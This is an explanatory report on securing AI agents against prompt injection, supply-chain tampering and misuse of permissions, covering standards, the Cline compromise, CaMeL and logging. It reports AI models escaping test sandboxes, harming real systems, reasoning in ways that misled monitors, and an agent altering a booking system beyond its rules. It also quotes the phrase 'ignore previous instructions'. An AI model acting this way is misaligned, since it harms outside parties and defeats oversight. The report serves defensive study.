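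NIST has not settled how to solve this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also asks who may see an answer that an agent has compiled from several sources. For example, a clerk might be allowed to see the department's total salary bill and each colleague's working hours, but not the individual salaries that an assistant could estimate from them. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November NIST was still planning the project that would demonstrate solutions.

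One option, recommended by the security consultancy NCC Group, is to limit what a model can do according to the data it is currently exposed to. The assistant could start with permission to email any supplier and lose it as soon as outside text enters its context. But much of the assistant's usefulness comes from reading outside mail and acting on it, so the clerk would often have to approve messages. The alternative is a fixed menu of tasks, each with its own rights. This makes the assistant less flexible, but it seems worthwhile for an accounts department with perhaps ten common tasks.

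### The German and French zero trust principles

In August 2025, the German BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published joint principles for language model systems based on zero trust. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, as NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* explains. A university's catalogue entry, Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, lists the six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. ANSSI's own summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), also calls for transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions.

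The payment system therefore checks a query from the assistant's model as it would one from an unknown computer, even though the query comes from the company's own software. But authentication has a limited effect on a confused deputy. When a hidden instruction triggers an email, the request does come from the assistant, which has the right to send mail. The restrictions on output and the human approval are more likely to stop the email. The two agencies accept that "residual risks may remain" even if a company follows every principle, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025).

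Agents can also misuse their rights without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. A separate identity for the assistant would have made these changes easier to trace, but only tighter rights in the booking system would have prevented them.

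The evidence for least privilege in agents consists mainly of such cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and give no figures on how many attacks least privilege prevents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The company assistant reads payment records, so its work probably wouldn't qualify, however carefully the company set its permissions.

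### Isolation, and what happened in Anthropic's tests

For an AI system, a sandbox is often a virtual machine with its own files and a filter on outgoing connections. The filter should block everything except a short list of destinations. An assistant that handles invoices, for example, needs to reach the model provider's interface, the payment database and the mail server. If a hidden instruction makes it upload invoices to an unknown website, the filter blocks the connection, but it can't stop the assistant from emailing them, because the mail server has to be on the list.

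Isolation depends on the people who set up the boundary knowing where it is and, in practice, on most software not looking for gaps. Neither condition held in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

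In the case Anthropic considered most serious, the model accessed several hundred rows of live data belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed nothing.

In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. The July search had missed this case because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. An organisation can't easily tell what has left its sandboxes if it doesn't know which ones have internet access.

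A tester could have found this ordinary configuration failure, an open connection, by trying to reach an outside address before each run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. The company now asks partners to block internet access by default, keep the model's access keys outside the sandbox and verify the setup before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is unavailable. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which may be wrong.

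The models' behaviour also contributed. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it identified two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Researchers reran the malicious package incident from intermediate points, changing what Claude Mythos 5 saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

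In a simulated version of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models, this time correctly, identified the environment as a simulation.

An ordinary program in the same sandbox would probably never have used the open connection. An agent that has to reach a goal may look for one, so a configuration error that used to be harmless can now lead to a break-in. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

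It is less clear how far this applies to the company assistant. In the tests, the models were instructed to attack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for a separate investigation. For most companies, checking that the filter on outgoing connections works is more urgent than guarding against a model that breaks out through an unknown flaw. However, OpenAI's case shows that a correctly closed sandbox isn't always enough for the strongest models.

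The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supply chain problem rather than four independent model failures, because one outside firm built all four tests. That explains why the connection was open, but not why the models responded to it differently.

### Model files, signatures and inventories

Supply chain checks for ordinary software look for components that have known flaws or have been tampered with. If in doubt, an expert can read the source code, but a model consists of billions of numbers that an expert can't read in the same way.

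Some of the risks in the AI supply chain are conventional software risks. Developers have often stored models in pickle, a Python format whose files contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so merely loading a model from an untrusted source can run malicious code. Newer formats such as safetensors contain only the parameter values and a description of how they are arranged, so there is no code to execute. A company can require such a format and convert older files inside a sandbox.

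The rule has to cover everything that arrives with the model, including scripts and datasets. Beardslee reports in *Episode II* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, traced a 2026 break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited a loader that could run code from elsewhere.

Signing protects a file from undetected changes after its publisher has finished it. The publisher calculates the file's fingerprint, a short value that changes if even one parameter changes, and signs this fingerprint with a secret key. The company recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the file is the one the publisher signed. Fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint, so the company then has to sign its own version and record which original it came from.

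A valid signature shows that a model file hasn't changed since the provider signed it, but it is no evidence that the model behaves well. Suppose someone plants forged examples in the provider's training data so that the model approves any invoice containing a certain three-word phrase. If the provider doesn't notice and signs and publishes the model, every signature check will still succeed.

Testing is unlikely to find the phrase either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 2,700 years to finish. Researchers may find better ways to search for back doors, but the signature doesn't help with that search.

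| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format without executable code | Code that runs on loading | Poisoned parameters, separate scripts |
| Signature | Changes after signing | Anything wrong before signing |
| Inventory | Systems that use a component known to be bad | Problems nobody has discovered yet |
| Behaviour tests | Faults that the test inputs trigger | Rare triggers |

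An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components of a product. The G7 cybersecurity agencies have extended the idea to AI. Kühn's slides describe their work on minimum contents for such a list, which was published in May 2026 according to ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. For the assistant, the company might record the model's exact version, its publisher, the model it derives from, any known training datasets, the document store and each tool. If someone later finds that a dataset was poisoned, the company can quickly check whether it is affected.

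The inventory is only as reliable as what suppliers disclose, and model providers may disclose little about their training data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent's tools may also load new packages while running. An inventory may therefore be out of date within hours. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, which limits what the agent can add.

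### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers added a second AI agent to sort users' problem reports. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the platform that hosts Cline's code, could submit a report. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could get the sorting agent to run commands, a flaw he describes in *Clinejection*.

The maintainers had restricted the sorting agent's access token. But the agent shared stored build files with the process that published nightly test versions, which gave an attacker a way to obtain that process's credentials. Those credentials could also publish official releases. Restricting the token was sensible, but it didn't limit what the agent could reach indirectly.

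Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without a substantive reply, then published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February someone used the token that should have been deleted to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. StepSecurity counts about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before the maintainers withdrew it.

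Khan could not establish for certain how the attacker had obtained the token. A second investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker had found Khan's publicly visible test and used the sorting agent to steal credentials. It also objects to Cline's low severity rating for the incident. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, like Cline, considers the impact low. That seems right for the harm done, since the attacker left the main program unchanged, but not for the harm that was possible, since the same access could have delivered malware.

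According to Endor Labs, the release's metadata showed that the attacker had bypassed Cline's usual publishing process. Users who required proof of that process could therefore have rejected the release, but checking only that it came from Cline's account would not have exposed the problem. Cline also audited its earlier releases by comparing them with the public source code. A company that downloads a model has no comparable check, because it would need the training data and a great deal of computing power to reproduce the model, and even then might not get an identical file.

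Almost all the fixes Khan recommends are conventional. The sorting agent should only have been able to read files and use the few GitHub functions it needed. The release process should not have reused stored build files, and test versions should have had their own publishing identity. These measures limit what a misled agent can reach, so they would have helped even if every model in the chain had remained easy to fool.

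### What to log, and for how long

Logs of ordinary software record events such as a login or a deleted file. An investigator who knows the program can usually work out why it acted, or run it again with the same input. An AI system needs a fuller record, because text from many sources may have influenced each action.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, operator's instructions, tool descriptions | Did something change before the incident? | Very little about people |
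| User's identity and request | Who asked for what? | Private questions from staff |
| Retrieved text, with its version | What could have influenced the model? | Contracts, mail, salaries |
| Tool call, account used, approval and result | What happened, and who allowed it? | Recipients, payment details |
| The model's written reasoning, if available | How did the model account for its action? | Anything in the context |

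Logs that keep the full context of every model run grow quickly. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and runs the model five times for each, with 80 kilobytes of context per run. Full copies take up 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. Storing that much is affordable, but finding anything in it is hard. Much of the text is repeated, since each run's context includes most of the previous one. The company can save space by storing each document once and recording only its fingerprint in the log.

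Privacy is the larger problem, because logged copies often have weaker access rules than the originals. A clerk who can't open the salary file might find its contents in the assistant's log. European data protection law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. The company might keep tool calls for a year but full text for only 60 days, and require two people to open the text together. If a planted instruction takes effect more than 60 days after the model read it, the full text will be gone, but an investigator could still use the fingerprint to check whether a surviving document is the one the model read.

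The agent must not be able to change its own log. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent does so because its rights allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding every deletion request until a person has reviewed it. The problem has also occurred in practice. METR investigated OpenAI's incident in August 2026, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that spoofed transcripts made up 7 percent of those METR examined.

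### Why a log does not reliably explain an action

Even a complete and genuine log may not reveal why a model acted. In a confused deputy attack, for example, the log shows an authorised agent making a permitted call. The model's written reasoning may not explain the action either, because it is also output from the model and is not guaranteed to reflect what produced the action.

A model's stated reasoning can mislead investigators, as Anthropic's two accounts of its test incidents show. In July the company concluded from repeated statements in its models' reasoning that they had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Other copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw only individual results from the incident, not the rest of the transcript, were much more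 likely to recognise a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

A model's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. These monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. For the company assistant, an alarm on any email to an unlisted address is therefore safer than one that depends on how the model justifies the email.

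A good log still lets investigators test an explanation. Suppose the assistant has mailed ten invoices to an outsider, and the log contains the full context. An investigator can disconnect the mail tool and run the model on that context 100 times with the suspicious invoice and 100 times without it. If the model tries to send the invoices in 40 of the runs with the suspicious invoice and in none of the others, that invoice very probably caused the leak. Anthropic's reruns followed the same logic. The test requires the full text, which the company may have deleted for privacy reasons, and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

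## Prompt injection and the limits of input validation

Least privilege, isolation and logging limit or record the damage once the assistant has followed a hidden instruction. Developers of ordinary software would also use input validation, in which a program checks what arrives from outside and rejects or neutralises anything that could act as a command. For databases, developers eventually found a better defence than checking input, but the same may not be possible for language models.

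### The cure for SQL injection

Suppose the accounts department has a search page for invoices. The program behind it builds a database command by putting whatever the clerk types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Miller'`

Someone who types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` closes the quotation marks early and adds a condition:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'`

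Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every supplier's invoices. The developer could ban apostrophes, but then nobody could search for O'Brien. The program could instead neutralise special characters, but this fails if a developer forgets to do it on one page out of fifty.

A parameterised query avoids the problem. The program sends `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?` and passes the name separately. The database parses the command before it processes the name, so the name can't change the command's structure. It searches for a supplier called "x' OR 'a' = 'a" and finds none. The developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type, and a reviewer can confirm the fix by reading the code.

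### One sequence, two correct answers

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to translate a supplier's note into German, and the note consists of one sentence. Without any markings, the model receives this text:

"Translate this note into German. Please write in capital letters."

Suppose a clerk asks a model to translate a note into German, and the note contains a sentence asking for capital letters. The model should translate that sentence like the rest of the note. If the clerk typed the request instead, the model should write its translation in capitals. The text up to and including the request could be identical in both cases, so the words alone don't show who wrote them.

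Markers around the note are no firm boundary, because an attacker can forge them, as HiddenLayer did in its attack on OpenClaw.

An AI assistant can't simply ignore every instruction in a document. An invoice may include an instruction to quote a reference number with the payment, and a good assistant would follow it. A database never has to treat a customer's surname as an instruction, but much of an assistant's usefulness comes from its ability to act on what other people have written.

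### The British argument against the comparison

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 8 December 2025 that security staff often misunderstand prompt injection because they know SQL injection so well. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database treats instructions and data differently, whereas for a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Defences that try to teach the model the difference are therefore adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

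David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that they can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful. In this view, companies should manage that confusion as a lasting risk, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

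The argument concerns guarantees, so low failure rates in tests don't refute it. It also doesn't imply that every system with a language model is insecure. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and in particular reducing the model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails the company can't look up its payments, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. NCC Group similarly advises tying a model's rights to the data it is exposed to.

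The history of SQL injection gives some idea of what to expect from prompt injection. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of them were protected. It took a decade of breaches to establish better defaults. David C fears a similar wave as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. This wave could last longer, because prompt injection lacks the kind of ready cure that web developers only had to adopt.

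### Filters

An input filter examines text before the model receives it. The simplest kind blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on blocked phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Most newer filters are themselves models that classify whether a text is an injection.

Such filters also block harmless text. A security newsletter that warns about prompt injection, for instance, may quote the phrases a filter has learned to recognise. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes PIGuard, a filter trained to make fewer such mistakes, and NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing typical trigger words. According to the paper, PIGuard still evaluates only the text, not what the particular agent is supposed to do.

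Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 documents a day and ten of them contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless documents will raise about 110 alarms a day, of which 100 are false. It will also miss an attack every two days on average. If the company makes the filter stricter, the clerks will have to release more genuine invoices by hand, and they will probably start releasing them unread.

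Some filters remove the suspicious part and pass on the rest. DataFilter, also described in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, takes the user's request into account when selecting what to remove. But all these methods assume that malicious text differs from harmless text when it arrives, and *APEX* (2026) points out that an attacker can phrase an injection as ordinary text relevant to the task. For example, if an invoice gives a new address for correspondence, the recipient can't tell from the wording whether the address is genuine, but might be able to by checking the company's supplier list.

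Output filters check what the model produces before another program uses it. For example, a filter may look for a web address with confidential text attached, which sends that text to an attacker when a user's browser opens it. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot could leak data this way. An output filter works best when it compares something definite, such as a link's destination, with a fixed list. A filter that has to judge whether a sentence sounds suspicious has the same weakness as an input filter.

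*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured the effect of cleaning messages in a system of six cooperating agents. Its filter checked every message that entered or left an agent. This cut the success rate of indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in outside material, from 43 to 9.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but far too little against an attacker who can keep trying.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

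Model providers also train their models to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from documents and tools has no authority of its own. In training, the model receives conflicting instructions and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked ones. In principle, such a model could quote the reference number on the invoice, since that serves the clerk's request, and refuse to mail ten invoices to a stranger, which does not.

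Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company built for this purpose. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the operator's instructions.

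OpenAI also commissioned tests from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems. The model was tested with its additional safeguards switched on, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions in early 2026. The Decoder also reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, and Anthropic's own tests of browser agents.

| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attacker's success |
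|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average over single queries | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan: coding, computer use, other tools | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic: 129 browser scenarios | Successful attacks | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of forty, partly because they count different things. Gray Swan's 8.5 percent over 15 attempts would be about 0.6 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent. The two Gray Swan results may also come from different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so they are a poor basis for choosing between the two companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe a company's test environments,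 not the probability of a break-in at a customer.

For the company assistant, an attack success rate of 0.21 percent would be good but not negligible. If it received ten malicious invoices a day, one attack would succeed about every seven weeks.

The environment in which a model operates can affect its vulnerability to prompt injection more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

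Those last two figures also show that the attempts were not independent. If they had been, each with a 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to attack and others very hard. A company that knows only the average can't tell whether its own assistant is easy or hard to attack, so it has to test that assistant.

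The quality of the attacker matters just as much. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against an older model, GPT-5.1, on a copy of an existing test. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13 percent. A supplier that relied on human testers and honestly reported 13 percent would have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could do.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that published filters and specially trained models have generally remained vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A provider's statement that it trained on a million attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection unless it also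 shows how much those attacks differed.

A model can also improve on injection tests and get worse elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. The September results for GPT-6 Astra are much better than those for its predecessor, but an attacker with 15 attempts still succeeds in one scenario out of twelve, so the model does not provide a boundary like the one in a database. Training is worthwhile, and companies should use the most resistant model they can get, but nothing important should depend on the model resisting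 every time.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

Other researchers accept that a model may follow hidden instructions, so they design the software around it to limit the effects. The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models, one that can take actions and one that reads untrusted text.

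*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a small program in a restricted form of Python. For the clerk's question about the October invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Printing firm", "October")
number = extract(invoice, "invoice number")
payment = look_up_payment(number)
if not payment.paid:
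    send_mail(to=supplier_list["Printing firm"],
              text=payment.due_date)
```

At this point no model has read the invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. For the second line, it passes the invoice to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools and requests the invoice number. This model may well be misled by the hidden instruction to send ten invoices to an outsider, but it can only return a value. The interpreter stores the value under the name `number` and continues. The program has no line that sends invoices, and the planning model never receives the hidden instruction.

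The fixed plan limits which actions the assistant can take, but an attacker can still falsify the data used in them. If the quarantined model returns the number of another invoice, the assistant looks up the wrong payment and may give the printer the wrong date.

False data become dangerous when they determine where something is sent. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a copy of the contract "to the address in the printer's last email". The plan is sound, but the address comes from outside text. To handle such cases, CaMeL attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. The labels record where the value came from, and the interpreter keeps them when it combines values. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. A rule for the mail tool might allow contracts to be sent only to addresses from the supplier list. The address from the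 email has the wrong label, so the interpreter refuses to send the contract or asks the clerk first.

The separation works only if the request is trustworthy. If the clerk copies a stranger's entire email into the request, the planning model receives the stranger's text as part of its instructions.

### Results and cost

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents carry out everyday tasks and some of the material they read contains injected instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks there while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was far more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Those defences were removing unneeded tools in advance, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request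 after that text.

Simulated tasks probably understate this drawback, because the people who write them know in advance what a solution looks like. *ClawGuard* (2026) considers CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose each tool call based on the last result. If the clerk says, "Sort out whatever the printer is complaining about", the planning model can't write a useful program without knowing what the problem is. *ClawGuard* presents a competing method, so its criticism is not impartial, but it follows directly from how CaMeL works.

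*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems hold relative to rules defined beforehand, and raises the question of where these rules should come from. An accounts department can list who may receive a contract, but a general-purpose assistant with fifty tools needs far more rules. If a rule is too permissive, the attack succeeds even if every label is correct.

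*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines what companies would need in order to use the design. A Python program can change course in many ways while it runs, for example when an error occurs, so it is hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper suggests a purpose-built language with the labels in its type system, so that a compiler could reject an unsafe plan before the assistant acts on it.

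### Later designs

*CaMeLoT* also aims to check plans in advance, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. For example, a rule could require that no contract is sent before it is approved, or that every request eventually gets an answer. CaMeL checks its rules only when a tool call is due, so it could change a payment record and then block the matching email. Checking the whole plan first could prevent this.

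*Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with cooperating agents. An agent that reads an instruction hidden in a database may pass it to another agent in a message. If the second agent treats the message as a trusted request, it bases its plan on the attacker's text. This can happen even when each agent is well protected on its own, so the labels have to be passed along with the message.

Labels are also easy to lose when a model rephrases text, as *APEX* points out. If a model summarises twenty emails in one paragraph, it is unclear which sentence came from which sender. Treating the whole paragraph as untrusted is safe, but soon leaves the assistant with nothing it may act on. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* mentions research on more permissive labelling, which reduces this problem.

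A simpler approach is to have one agent read the text and another act on it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. Two of them (0.31 percent) succeeded when the agent that read the text had no access to the tools for acting on it. Requiring the agents to exchange only structured fields, not free text, cut the success rate to 14.18 percent on its own and to zero when combined with the separation.

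The comparison of the two measures is informative because the separation doesn't depend on the model behaving correctly. The absence of successful attacks is less informative, because the attacks came from a collection that worked against the old design and nobody had adapted them to the new one. Even for attacks of the same kind, 649 trials without a failure only put an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on the failure rate.

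MELON, a method that *ClawGuard* describes, compares two runs of the model. In the second run, the model receives the same documents but a neutral task instead of the user's. If this run produces the same tool call, such as one that emails invoices to an outsider, the user's request can't be the reason, so the system blocks the call. This method could suit open-ended agents because it needs no fixed plan. However, it requires additional runs of the model and has to infer an attack from the model's behaviour.

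### Ideas from the 1970s

Most of the security of CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, comes from older work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites "A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow" from 1976 alongside CaMeL and similar systems. A lattice model assigns every piece of information to a class and sets rules for which classes may flow into which. Information from a secret file may flow into another secret file but not into a public one. A value computed from a secret number and a public number counts as secret.

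The same method can protect against tampering if its rules are reversed. Trusted values may then influence untrusted ones, but an address from a stranger's email may not influence where the company sends a contract. CaMeL's labels apply this idea to the variables in a plan. In 1977, "Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow" proposed checking a program's information flows before it runs. *CaMeLoT* now tries to do this for plans that a model has written.

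CaMeL's fixed plan also has a precedent in noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982 as, roughly, the property that nothing one group of users does can affect what another group observes. CaMeL is designed to enforce a weaker property, under which the text of the invoice may affect the values in the plan but can't add an action.

These ideas were never popular in ordinary office software, because labelling every value is laborious and the labels tend to spread until hardly anything may leave the system. They may do better with AI agents, because an agent's plan for one request is only a few lines long, while a conventional business application has hundreds of thousands of lines. An agent also reads far more text from strangers, so a company gains more from tracking where that text goes.

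### Is prompt injection just social engineering?

On one view, prompt injection is merely social engineering of a machine, and companies can handle it as they have always handled fraud. Criminals already use forged invoices to trick employees into paying the wrong account, and no standard requires employees who can't be fooled.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in March 2026. According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI advised that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, so developers should design systems to limit the effects of a successful manipulation. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company introduced a defence called "Safe Url" on this basis.

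The comparison supports that conclusion. Banks and accounts departments require a second signature for large payments and call suppliers back on a known number when their bank details change. Both measures work even if the clerk believes the forged letter, and both would work for an AI assistant. The comparison also shows why injections are hard to filter out, since a good forgery looks like any other business letter.

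An AI assistant can be riskier than a clerk doing the same job. It can read white text on an invoice that a clerk would never see. A fraudster who tries one story on fifty clerks will get different reactions, and some clerks will warn their colleagues, but fifty companies that use the same model may all be vulnerable to the same wording. The attacker can also rehearse in private on a copy of the model, or on the same public service, without alerting any of the victims.

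The comparison with a clerk is too pessimistic in another respect. CaMeL uses two models for every request, one that reads untrusted data but cannot act on it, and another that acts but never receives that data. An employer cannot divide a clerk in this way. A provider can also test a model against thousands of attacks overnight and deliver an improved version to all its customers, which is impossible with staff training.

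### Requirements that don't depend on a perfect filter

OWASP's ASVS can require protection against SQL injection because a tester can check the code for parameterised queries. A requirement that an assistant "prevents prompt injection" would be useless because no tester could confirm it and a supplier could claim to meet it with any filter. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk.

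A standard can instead require that the system stays within its limits even when an attacker fully controls the model. David C describes the worst case as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. A tester can reproduce this without writing a malicious invoice, by replacing the model that reads outside text with a short script that always produces hostile output. If the script can't get the mail tool to send a contract to a stranger, no injected text can do so by the same route. Like the test of OWASP's approval gate, this test gives a repeatable result that stays valid when the provider changes the model.

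| Requirement | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|
| Outside text cannot determine which tools run or who receives confidential data | Replace the model that reads it with a hostile script and try every tool |
| After reading a stranger's text, the model loses any rights the stranger would not have | Give it such a text, then request a payment record |
| The supplier states how often attacks succeed, with the attacker, number of attempts, safeguards and false alarms | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
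| Staff respond to repeated blocked tool calls | Trigger several and time the response |

The last requirement follows from David C's observation that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Failed tool calls may be the only early sign of these attempts, and a company that stores them without checking them will notice the attack only when it succeeds.

David C's steps follow the ETSI specification that became EN 304 223, so such requirements would fit into an existing standard. They would be hardest to meet for open-ended agents, which users value because nobody has fixed in advance what they may do. Such an agent could still meet the first requirement if a person approved each sensitive action, or if it had no access to confidential data while it read outside text. If neither is acceptable, the standard should require the company to record who accepted the remaining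 risk and what an attacker could do with each of the agent's tools.

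## Identifying, scoring and repairing vulnerabilities in AI systems

Researchers will keep finding flaws in AI systems that already meet a standard, and somebody has to record, rate and repair them. The software industry has a well-established procedure for this, but it works less well for many flaws in AI systems, because they have no definite location, don't behave the same way every time or remain after an update.

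### From report to patch

Suppose the company buys a program for viewing invoices, and a researcher finds that anyone can open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The researcher reports this privately to the supplier. The supplier reproduces the fault, writes an update and usually asks the researcher to stay silent until the update is ready.

Meanwhile, a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, reserves one for the flaw. Many suppliers are authorities for their own products. The CVE record lists the affected versions, the CWE class of the weakness (here, a missing check on access rights) and usually a CVSS score. When the update is ready, the supplier publishes the record and an advisory. The company's security staff can then compare the listed versions with their inventory and decide how urgently to install the update.

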